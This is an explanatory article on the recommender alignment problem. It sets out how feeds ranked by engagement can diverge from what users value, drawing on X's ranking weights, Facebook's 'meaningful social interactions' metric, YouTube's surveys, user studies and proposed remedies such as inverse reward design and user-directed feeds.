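# The recommender alignment problem: engagement measures versus what users value

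## What is the recommender alignment problem?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video to play, the songs in a playlist or the products an online shop shows a visitor. Unlike search engines, recommender systems usually work without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of news, where a reader cannot search for an event she has not yet heard of.

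Most recommender systems choose items by predicting engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, sharing or watching, and the time spent on it. People engage with many items they do not value, some of which may be bad for them. The recommender alignment problem is the task of making recommendations fit the goals of the people a system serves and affects.

Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings rather than engagement. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion network Usenet, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix also started with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's write-up of its September 2020 workshop. Designers therefore turned to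 behaviour they could record without asking users for ratings, such as clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using click histories to personalise its pages.

### How a feed is ranked

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking method than most platforms. When a user opens the For You timeline, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, by the count in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code. Filters drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that look unsafe. In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), researchers followed a single post through the rest of the process. A model predicts, for this user and this post, the probability of each kind of engagement: a like, a reply, a repost and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

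$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Twitter first released its weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this the first such disclosure by a major platform. He found the design itself unremarkable because most large platforms use a similar one.

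In August 2026 X published a new set of weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose that three posts compete for the top of one user's feed, and that only likes, replies and "not interested" matter. With made-up probabilities, the sums come out like this:

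| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political provocation | 4% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.020 + 0.300 − 0.173 = 0.147 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.043 = 0.107 |
| Explainer on the local water supply | 6% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.030 + 0.025 − 0.022 = 0.033 |

The provocation ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. With a reply weight of 4 instead of 5, the photo ranks first, scoring 0.097 to the provocation's 0.087. With a weight of 13.5, its value at Twitter in 2023, the provocation scores more than three times as high as the photo. The predictions are the same in every case. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's algorithm, describes the probabilities as a forecast of how users will react and the weights as the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

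The weights don't show that judgement directly, because each one reflects both how much X cares about an action and how rare the action is. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day, as Antipov recounts. The report weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a very large weight it would have almost no effect on the score.

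### Proxies and preferences

None of those probabilities measures whether the user was glad to have seen the post. Together they form a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Partnership on AI gives the example of early news recommenders, which treated "the user clicked on the headline" as if it meant "valuable to the user". Clickbait gets clicks even when users don't find the article valuable.

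The recommender alignment problem is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it as a target. A click on a headline is decent evidence of interest as long as publishers don't write headlines to attract clicks. Once recommenders use clicks to choose which articles to show, publishers start writing headlines that attract them, and a click becomes weaker evidence about the article.

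Ranking by engagement also relies on revealed preferences, which are what an observer infers people want from what they do. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. The two can conflict over the same post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for them. Surveys are flawed too, because the people who answer them differ from those who ignore them, and frequent questions wear respondents out.

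Companies also track retention, a slower signal of whether users keep choosing to return to a platform, through measures such as daily active users. Subscription services depend on retention because they earn nothing more from a customer who cancels, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that current recommender designs struggle with long-term outcomes of this kind. Retention is still a measure of behaviour, and therefore a proxy for what users value. It probably reflects a user's considered judgement better than a click does, because the user decides again each day whether to return, but people also come back out of habit.

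### The paper and its definition

Jonathan Stray, Ivan Vendrov, Jeremy Nixon, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell grouped these difficulties under the name "recommender alignment problem" in a short paper that exists in two versions. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell presented *What are you optimizing for?* in July 2020 at a workshop on participatory machine learning at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Stray and Adler worked at Partnership on AI at the time, and Hadfield-Menell at the University of California, Berkeley. The workshop accepted papers of up to four pages and published no proceedings, according to its website, *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning* (Kulynych, Madras and colleagues, 2020).

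In July 2021 a nearly identical text appeared as a preprint. It added Vendrov and Nixon as authors, bringing the total to five, with a note that their employer had earlier decided the paper should not carry their names. Citations commonly misdate the workshop to 2021, but only the preprint is from that year.

The idea of recommender alignment comes from research on AI alignment, where the value alignment problem is how to ensure that a system's behaviour fits the values of its principal, the person or group on whose behalf it should act. A personal assistant's principal is fairly clear, but a recommender has several candidates. Under the paper's definition, recommendations should align with the goals of all of them, namely users, system designers and society as a whole. Those goals often conflict. Sellers and musicians want exposure, readers want something worth reading, and the operator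 needs both groups to stay. People who never open the app can lose out too, as when driving directions send many cars through a quiet neighbourhood.

Stray and colleagues say that they are interested in building controls that would let a wide range of people steer a recommender, and that they will not catalogue the ethical issues around recommenders or rank the values at stake. That is a reasonable scope for a four-page paper, but it leaves them with an incomplete definition, which does not settle which recommendation counts as aligned when a user's goals conflict with society's.

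The paper doesn't mention Goodhart either, though his law applies throughout. It describes how optimising for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles over good content, and how designers then looked for metrics that were harder to game.

### Values engineering

Much of the paper surveys what companies had already done about such failures. In a common method, which the paper names values engineering, companies train classifiers on human labels of a valued or unwanted quality and use them to adjust recommendations. A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as "clickbait" and "not clickbait". The paper divides this work into identification, operationalisation and adjustment, and companies have taken clickbait through all three stages.

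During identification, designers notice a bad outcome and choose a concept to describe it. For example, they might see that misleading titles get users to open videos they soon abandon, and then define "clickbait."

Operationalisation turns a concept, such as clickbait, into a procedure for finding instances of it. The first procedures for detecting clickbait relied on user behaviour. Yahoo and Facebook both used dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the recommendations, and Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it. A reader who returns after four seconds has probably met a misleading headline, but she may instead have wanted a football score and found it at once. Stray and colleagues conclude that such hand-designed metrics usually fail to capture even simple and uncontroversial concepts. Flipboard and Facebook moved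 on to classifiers trained on examples of clickbait labelled by people. Stray and colleagues judge these classifiers more effective and credit the combination of more human feedback with a more flexible model, though they give no figures for the comparison.

Adjustment is the use of the new measure to change what people see, and engineers can do it at three points:

- At training, they add the concept to the objectives that the ranking model learns, next to clicks and likes.
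- At launch, the company tracks how common clickbait is across its feeds and favours releasing those changes to the product that reduce it.
- At serving, the system removes, adds or re-ranks particular items according to the classifier's verdict, sometimes after a person has checked.

X now seems to be going through the same cycle with replies. Clickbait began in much the same way, when platforms rewarded an action and some people learned to provoke it for its own sake. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick's reading of the code from December 2026, describes new labels for posts that fish for replies. X says its system does not count predicted replies to such a post when ranking it. One of the switches is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be live yet. In the table above, the label would remove the political provocation's 0.300 for replies and drop it from first place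 to last.

Clickbait is an easy case because few people defend it. Harassment is harder because the meaning of a remark depends on who makes it and where. The *New York Times* used a "toxicity" model from the technology group Jigsaw to sort readers' comments before human moderators saw them, but such classifiers can misread remarks in ways that correlate with race and gender. Classifiers play an even smaller role in judging misinformation, since checking a video may require finding and speaking to a witness. Platforms mostly train models to recognise suspect websites and accounts, or near-copies of already debunked items, and rely on fact-checkers and users who flag false stories to judge what is true.

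All these cases concern what to remove, which leaves open what to recommend instead. A news recommender that avoids every falsehood still has to pick among true stories, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out. Some companies have therefore tried to promote something good. Spotify has to satisfy both listeners and artists, since either group may leave if it is poorly matched with the other, and most of the attention in music markets tends to go to a few stars. The company chose to define a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity, which a program can check.

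Operationalising fairness as a rule, as Spotify did, lets engineers build towards it and test whether a new version of the software satisfies the rule better than the old one. But the rule covers only one meaning of fairness. A playlist with songs only by men could satisfy it, and Spotify has discussed the representation of demographic groups as a separate matter. Twitter's attempt to measure "healthy conversation" needed several components, including shared attention and receptivity, and a prototype used models trained on human labels. Facebook changed its ranking in 2017 and 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", with well-being itself as the aim.

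### The authors' complaints

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that values engineering has worked for a variety of issues, but they propose four remedies because they think the practice is fundamentally reactive. Companies address problems one at a time, often after the harm has spread, and fixing one problem can create another that is harder to measure. Their example is the move from clicks to time spent in the app, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Addiction is harder to measure because an unhealthy habit takes months to form and looks like success in the engagement data, whereas users can recognize a misleading headline within seconds.

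They also object that user research, a new metric, a labelled dataset and a trained classifier take months if not years, which is too slow for any company to process all the complaints of billions of people in millions of communities. This objection has probably weakened since 2020. Mick reports that X labels reply-fishing with a check that uses the language model Grok, and that X added these labels on 19 November without using them, then began consulting them as it built each feed within a few weeks. If a language model can apply a new concept from a written description, companies may need fewer labelled examples, or none.

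Faster classifiers do much less to address the last criticism, which is about who decides what counts as a problem. Designers fix the problems they notice, and they most readily notice those that affect them and their social circles. Their moral views also shape which outcomes they choose to define and build datasets for, and users and other stakeholders have seldom had a part in that choice.

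## Why can a feed that holds attention fail its users?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a hypothetical platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still fails them because it infers what they want from what they do. The paper sets aside the obvious explanation for a bad feed, which is that it makes money because social media companies sell their users' attention to advertisers.

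"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely assumed that the guest wanted more.

### A model of one visit

The model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a visit:

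- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user would otherwise do with the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that impulse carries the user on to the next item, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

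A visit has two phases. During the first, the reflective self still wants more and gains $v - W$ per item. This phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. During the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling for as long as impulse lasts, which is $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Each of those items costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases together gives:

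$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It can foresee both phases, so the user stays away if utility would be negative.

The platform observes session length and never observes utility. Suppose that $W = 1$ and $v = 1.5$, and that the platform starts with $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$:

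| Change to the feed | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 10/11 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |

As $p$ rises and the content gets more moreish, visits grow from 10 items to 15 while their value to the user falls from 5 to zero. The user quits once $p$ exceeds $5/6$. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the user starts with positive utility and only $p$ changes, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with zero utility. The company would see engagement rise with each increase in $p$, then collapse when the user quits.

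In the last row, the company makes the content interesting for longer instead of appealing to impulse. Sessions last 11 items, as they do at $p = 0.5$, but utility is 5.5 instead of 4. Companies usually test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. If they compare session lengths, these two changes would look identical.

Moreish content can also be good content. Suppose each item gets more valuable as it gets harder to put down, with $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. Utility then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, where sessions again last 11 items. It then falls to zero near $p = 0.9$, where sessions are longest, at between 18 and 19 items. Engagement is a good guide to utility before the peak and a bad one after it, and session length alone doesn't show where the peak is.

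The model is probably too favorable to real platforms in two ways. Its users accurately predict what they will get from a visit, so on average nobody is worse off for having the app. It also leaves out addiction in the strict sense, where past use changes how a person feels with and without the product.

A feed can also fail people who have no trouble with self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the option they like best. In each round, a recommender offers two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items please everyone a little, while niche items delight a few people and disappoint most. Engagement counts each choice equally, whether the user likes the item a little or a lot. If fans of the niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows those items to anyone, and so never identifies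 their fans.

Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that starts by offering one item of each kind, then drops the niche items for users who seem not to want them. For a platform that values each future round at 99% of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53%. For a platform that cares only about the current round, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise utility by 29%. These figures depend on assumed utilities, so they don't estimate the effect on any real service. But they show that a difference in engagement too small to worry a company can accompany a large difference in utility for users.

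### YouTube moves from clicks to surveys

YouTube's early recommendations rewarded clicks, and clickbait followed. In 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, sent the company's leaders an email titled "Watch time, and only watch time". *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) takes this story from a book of interviews. YouTube began to favour watch time in its suggested videos in March 2012, and then in search. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 YouTube post by Goodrow, while total viewing time rose.

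YouTube told creators in 2012 that it took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers. Goodrow thought this was true by definition. In his view, someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video must be happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. This inference fails in the model above, because longer viewing is good evidence of happiness only when impulse plays little part in it.

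Creators adjusted to the new measure immediately. Some made their videos shorter, hoping viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach would work, because it was measuring how much a video added to the whole viewing session. TikTok gives weight to whether a viewer finishes a video, and clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate the app after it lifted its length limit. Narayanan suggests in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that short clips may do well because people are more likely to reach the end.

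YouTube did make some decisions that reduced watch time. When it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, viewing fell by half a percent within three weeks. After three months, according to Goodrow, it was above its old level. A company that ended the test after three weeks and looked only at watch time would have abandoned the change.

Since 2015, YouTube has also surveyed viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and the company checks its predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data. Goodrow explained the need for surveys by describing his own late nights watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, an example of the second phase of a visit as Kleinberg and colleagues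 describe it.

YouTube kept its older measures when it added the surveys. A 2019 technical paper from YouTube, which Stray quotes, lists both engagement and satisfaction objectives. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true without knowing how much weight YouTube gives each objective. YouTube also sometimes overrides satisfaction, demoting videos that claim the Earth is flat even though some viewers are very satisfied with them.

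### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Similarly, Facebook optimised for clicks, likes and comments until clickbait spread, then in 2015 turned to time spent reading and watching. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* (Metzler and Garcia, 2023), this change led to more passive viewing and fewer original posts.

In January 2018 Facebook announced a third goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research suggesting that contact with friends improves well-being and passive viewing does not. Internal documents showed a second motive, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

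Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that Facebook assigned to each interaction in early 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

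It had settled on these weights in little more than a month. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post as a result. The weights therefore mixed what users valued with what kept them posting. As the researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz, the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A comment needed only about five different words to count as substantial, so an insult could earn as many points as a message of condolence.

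The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, and people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the kind of posts that were now succeeding there. A list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had an interest in complaining. But a Facebook researcher who looked into the complaint in November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher also found that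 the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Each account is weak evidence by itself, because a party has good reason to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning, but the accounts are more convincing together, since Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

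In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew the "angry" emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*. Facebook cut the emoji's weight from 5 to 1.5, and then to zero in 2020.

Other fixes met more resistance. Staff proposed removing the boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. Facebook did so for civic and health topics in spring 2020, after the change reduced the spread of false content in early tests. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier as a proxy for well-being, and it was now holding back a remedy for the metric's side effects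 because the remedy might lower MSI.

### What users say about their feeds

Facebook's documents describe its incentives well but contain little about how individual users rated the posts they saw. Smitha Milli and colleagues collected such ratings for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveying 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They recorded the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated these tweets in shuffled order.

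Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD.

X has since changed its weights, so these results describe an earlier version of its feed. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

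Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each user had said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement algorithm's feed. Nearly all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences can be partisan too, although this test may exaggerate the problem because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of those, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

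In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found less of this bias. They gave young American adults a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like to see in an ideal feed. People engaged with low-quality sources about as much as with high-quality ones, but gave the high-quality ones significantly more coins.

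Twenty participants, aged 19 to 24, then each built a news feed from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They put more trustworthy sources at the top and mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did. Four of the twenty built feeds like those of an engagement algorithm. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would, and two because they didn't know which sources were reliable.

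The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out people who didn't have one. The participants also built their feeds for an invented person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. This made them less likely to choose posts just to look good, but people may choose a more balanced feed for a stranger than they would want for themselves.

### Does engagement ranking harm people?

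A gap between what people say they want and what they choose doesn't prove that a feed harms them. Someone who asks for science news and watches comedy may be describing the person she would like to be, and the comedy may be doing her good. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's reflective preferences are the ones that count. To find out whether feeds hurt people, researchers need to measure something other than this gap, such as mood.

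Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised experiments before the 2020 US election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. About 35,000 people took part, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). Some participants left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control groups left for only the first week. The six-week break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

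These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Effects may be larger in some groups. In exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The study also took place in the weeks before a bitter election, when being offline may help more than usual.

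Leaving Facebook removes the ranking algorithm along with friends' news, arguments and advertisements, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Metzler and Garcia reviewed the research on algorithms and called the evidence that algorithms drive unhealthy dynamics "very thin". They point to Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006, which worsened students' depression before the site had a recommendation algorithm, apparently because students compared themselves with others.

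Trials that changed only the ranking have found little effect on users. Guess and colleagues (2023) changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked people's feeds and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over up to three months. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a later trial of alternative rankings, found no effect on well-being.

This is fairly good evidence that changing one person's ranking does little to that person's mood or politics within a few months, but much weaker evidence about what ranking does to everyone at once. In such a trial, both groups read posts by the same publishers and parties, who write for the platform's usual algorithm. If that algorithm led a Polish party to attack its opponents more often, people in both groups would see the attacks, and comparing the groups would miss most of the effect. To measure it, researchers would have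 to change the ranking for whole communities or countries and wait for the people who write the posts to adapt.

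## Do the paper's remedies work?

Stray and colleagues wanted recommenders to learn from people what they value, rather than rely on designers to notice each problem. They proposed measuring alignment directly, involving users and other stakeholders in the design, letting systems learn values through ongoing interaction, and relying on judgments people make after reflection. Their paper gives each idea a few paragraphs and tests none of them. Later trials have tested some of the ideas much more thoroughly than others.

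### Measuring what users value

Governments already track well-being with survey questions and statistics, and the engineering association IEEE has gathered those most relevant to AI into a standard. These measures combine people's reports of how they feel ("I am tired") and what they did ("I went to work today") with figures such as the unemployment rate. Stray and colleagues expected standard ways of evaluating recommenders to speed up work on alignment.

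Broad measures such as well-being and polarization hardly respond even to large changes in ranking, so a company can't use them to choose between dozens of small ones. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected evidence at a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, puts the usual effect of a ranking change on well-being or polarization below 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the older one, which it had kept for some users for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, which the new ranking was supposed to improve.

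Surveys about single items, like YouTube's star ratings, give designers more useful information. A platform asks a small random sample of users whether a particular post was worth their time, then trains a model to predict a "yes" from features of the post, the user and the user's engagement. It adds the model's predictions for everyone else to the ranking formula as another term. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys.

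The estimates are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. They are too weak to tell what one person thinks of one post, but they can still improve a feed when a platform applies them to millions of posts. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

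The wording of a survey also affects its results. People seldom choose less than four on a five-point scale, so YouTube tried one that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey mostly added users' support to a judgment the company had already made. Questions about single posts also miss what people want from a feed as a whole, such as the balance of viewpoints that mattered to the young adults Kim and colleagues studied.

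### Giving stakeholders a vote

Stray and colleagues cite a 2019 project as an example of participation. It designed a matching system for a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and the non-profit's employees each helped build a model of their own preferences, including how they would trade efficiency against equity. For each decision, the models ranked the options and the system combined their rankings by a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each model ranks it.

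Suppose that a donation of bread could go to a nearby pantry, a shelter across town or a distant school in a poorer area. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. These rankings are invented:

| Option | Driver | Donor | Recipient | Employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shelter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
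| Distant school | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The shelter wins even though the pantry has more first-place rankings, because nobody ranks the shelter last. But without the school on the list, the pantry and the shelter tie at two points each. The people who choose the options or decide which groups vote can therefore change the result.

The project's researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people thought it fairer. This is encouraging evidence for a service with four identifiable groups and one kind of decision, but a social media feed has millions of communities and affects many people who never use it.

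The nearest thing at that scale is probably Community Notes, in which users of X write and rate corrections to other people's posts. Its algorithm favours notes rated as helpful by people who usually disagree. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that these notes did better at correcting false information. Users decide which notes appear, but they have no say in what the feed optimises.

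### Treating the metric as evidence

Stray and colleagues observed that the most troubling recommenders receive little deliberate input. Someone watching videos on autoplay can do little except keep watching or stop, while someone using a search engine types what she is looking for. They proposed that recommenders learn values through ongoing interaction, and suggested inverse reward design as one way to interpret the metrics that designers write.

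Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that a designer chooses a metric with particular situations in mind. The metric is good evidence about her goal in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the metric she wrote, $w^*$ her true goal and $M$ the setting she designed it for. They assume that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, V(\tilde{w}; w^*, M)\big)$$

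where $V$ is how well the system would serve the true goal in that setting if it optimised the metric, and $\beta$ is how good a designer she is. In other words, she probably picked a metric that worked where she tried it. The system then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the metric to the goals she might have had.

Here is how that might work for news, with invented figures. The designer tests her recommender on the first two articles and tells it to maximise clicks. The third article appears later.

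| Article | Clicks per 100 readers | Satisfied readers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10 | 8 |
| Routine report | 5 | 4 |
| Clickbait | 20 | 2 |

In the designer's tests, the click metric ranks the investigation first, so she would have been happy with it whether she wanted clicks or satisfied readers. Her choice of metric therefore doesn't reveal which she wanted. A system that treats clicks as the goal will recommend the clickbait. A cautious system allows for both goals and can judge each article by its lower score, which is 2 for the clickbait and 8 for the investigation.

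Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot in a small grid world. Its designer had rewarded it for reaching a target and staying off the grass, without thinking of lava. The robot drove through lava when it followed the reward exactly as written, but went around it when it used inverse reward design. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several metrics, each written for its own setting. For instance, a company could write separate weights for news, family photos and hobby groups, and let the system infer one goal that explains them all.

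The method is much harder to apply to a feed than to a grid. Someone has to include reader satisfaction among the possible goals and find a way to measure it before the system can infer it. The method also infers what the designer wanted, which may not be what users want. Facebook chose its 2018 weights partly to keep people posting, so even a perfect inference from those weights would include that aim.

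### Feeds that users direct

Language models let users state their goals themselves. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers supply feeds. The user describes a feed in ordinary words, and a language model turns the description into sources and criteria, which the user can edit. The tool then scores posts against the criteria. Fifteen Bluesky users tried it over several weeks. They discovered new material, filtered out toxic posts and felt more in control, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it.

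In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues gave users sliders for 19 values from a widely used psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Each slider set a weight between −1 and 1. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the system combined the weights and scores in the same way as X's ranking formula.

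In a first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When 250 others set the sliders themselves, they picked it out 63% of the time, and those who moved several sliders did so less often than those who moved one. The sliders changed the feeds noticeably, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues didn't ask whether people liked the result better.

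*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of asking people what they want from a feed. Each of the 400 participants wrote a description of a feed they wanted. About half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, topics and tone, while the rest wrote a second description with some written guidance. Everyone compared the feeds from their first and second attempts. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description and 23% had no preference. Written guidance made no significant difference.

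The interviews helped most when people had left out something important. One participant had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which leagues they followed. Others found the new feeds repetitive. An earlier pilot with 102 people found almost no difference, 40% to 38%. The researchers then revised the interviewer's instructions to avoid excessive detail. The studies show that an interview can improve a custom feed, but neither compared the feeds with a platform's engagement ranking, so they don't show whether people would give up their usual feed for a custom one.

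Few people may ever start an interview. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults also make a large difference. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when it was already on.

### Judging a feed afterwards

Stray and colleagues also suggest showing users a summary of what they watched and read over the past month, then asking how well it matches their goals. Some companies use versions of this idea under the name "regret test". Two of Stray's co-authors, Vendrov and Nixon, had proposed something similar in an earlier paper, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. Their monthly report would show time spent on politics, sport, entertainment and education, and let users set the proportions they would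 prefer.

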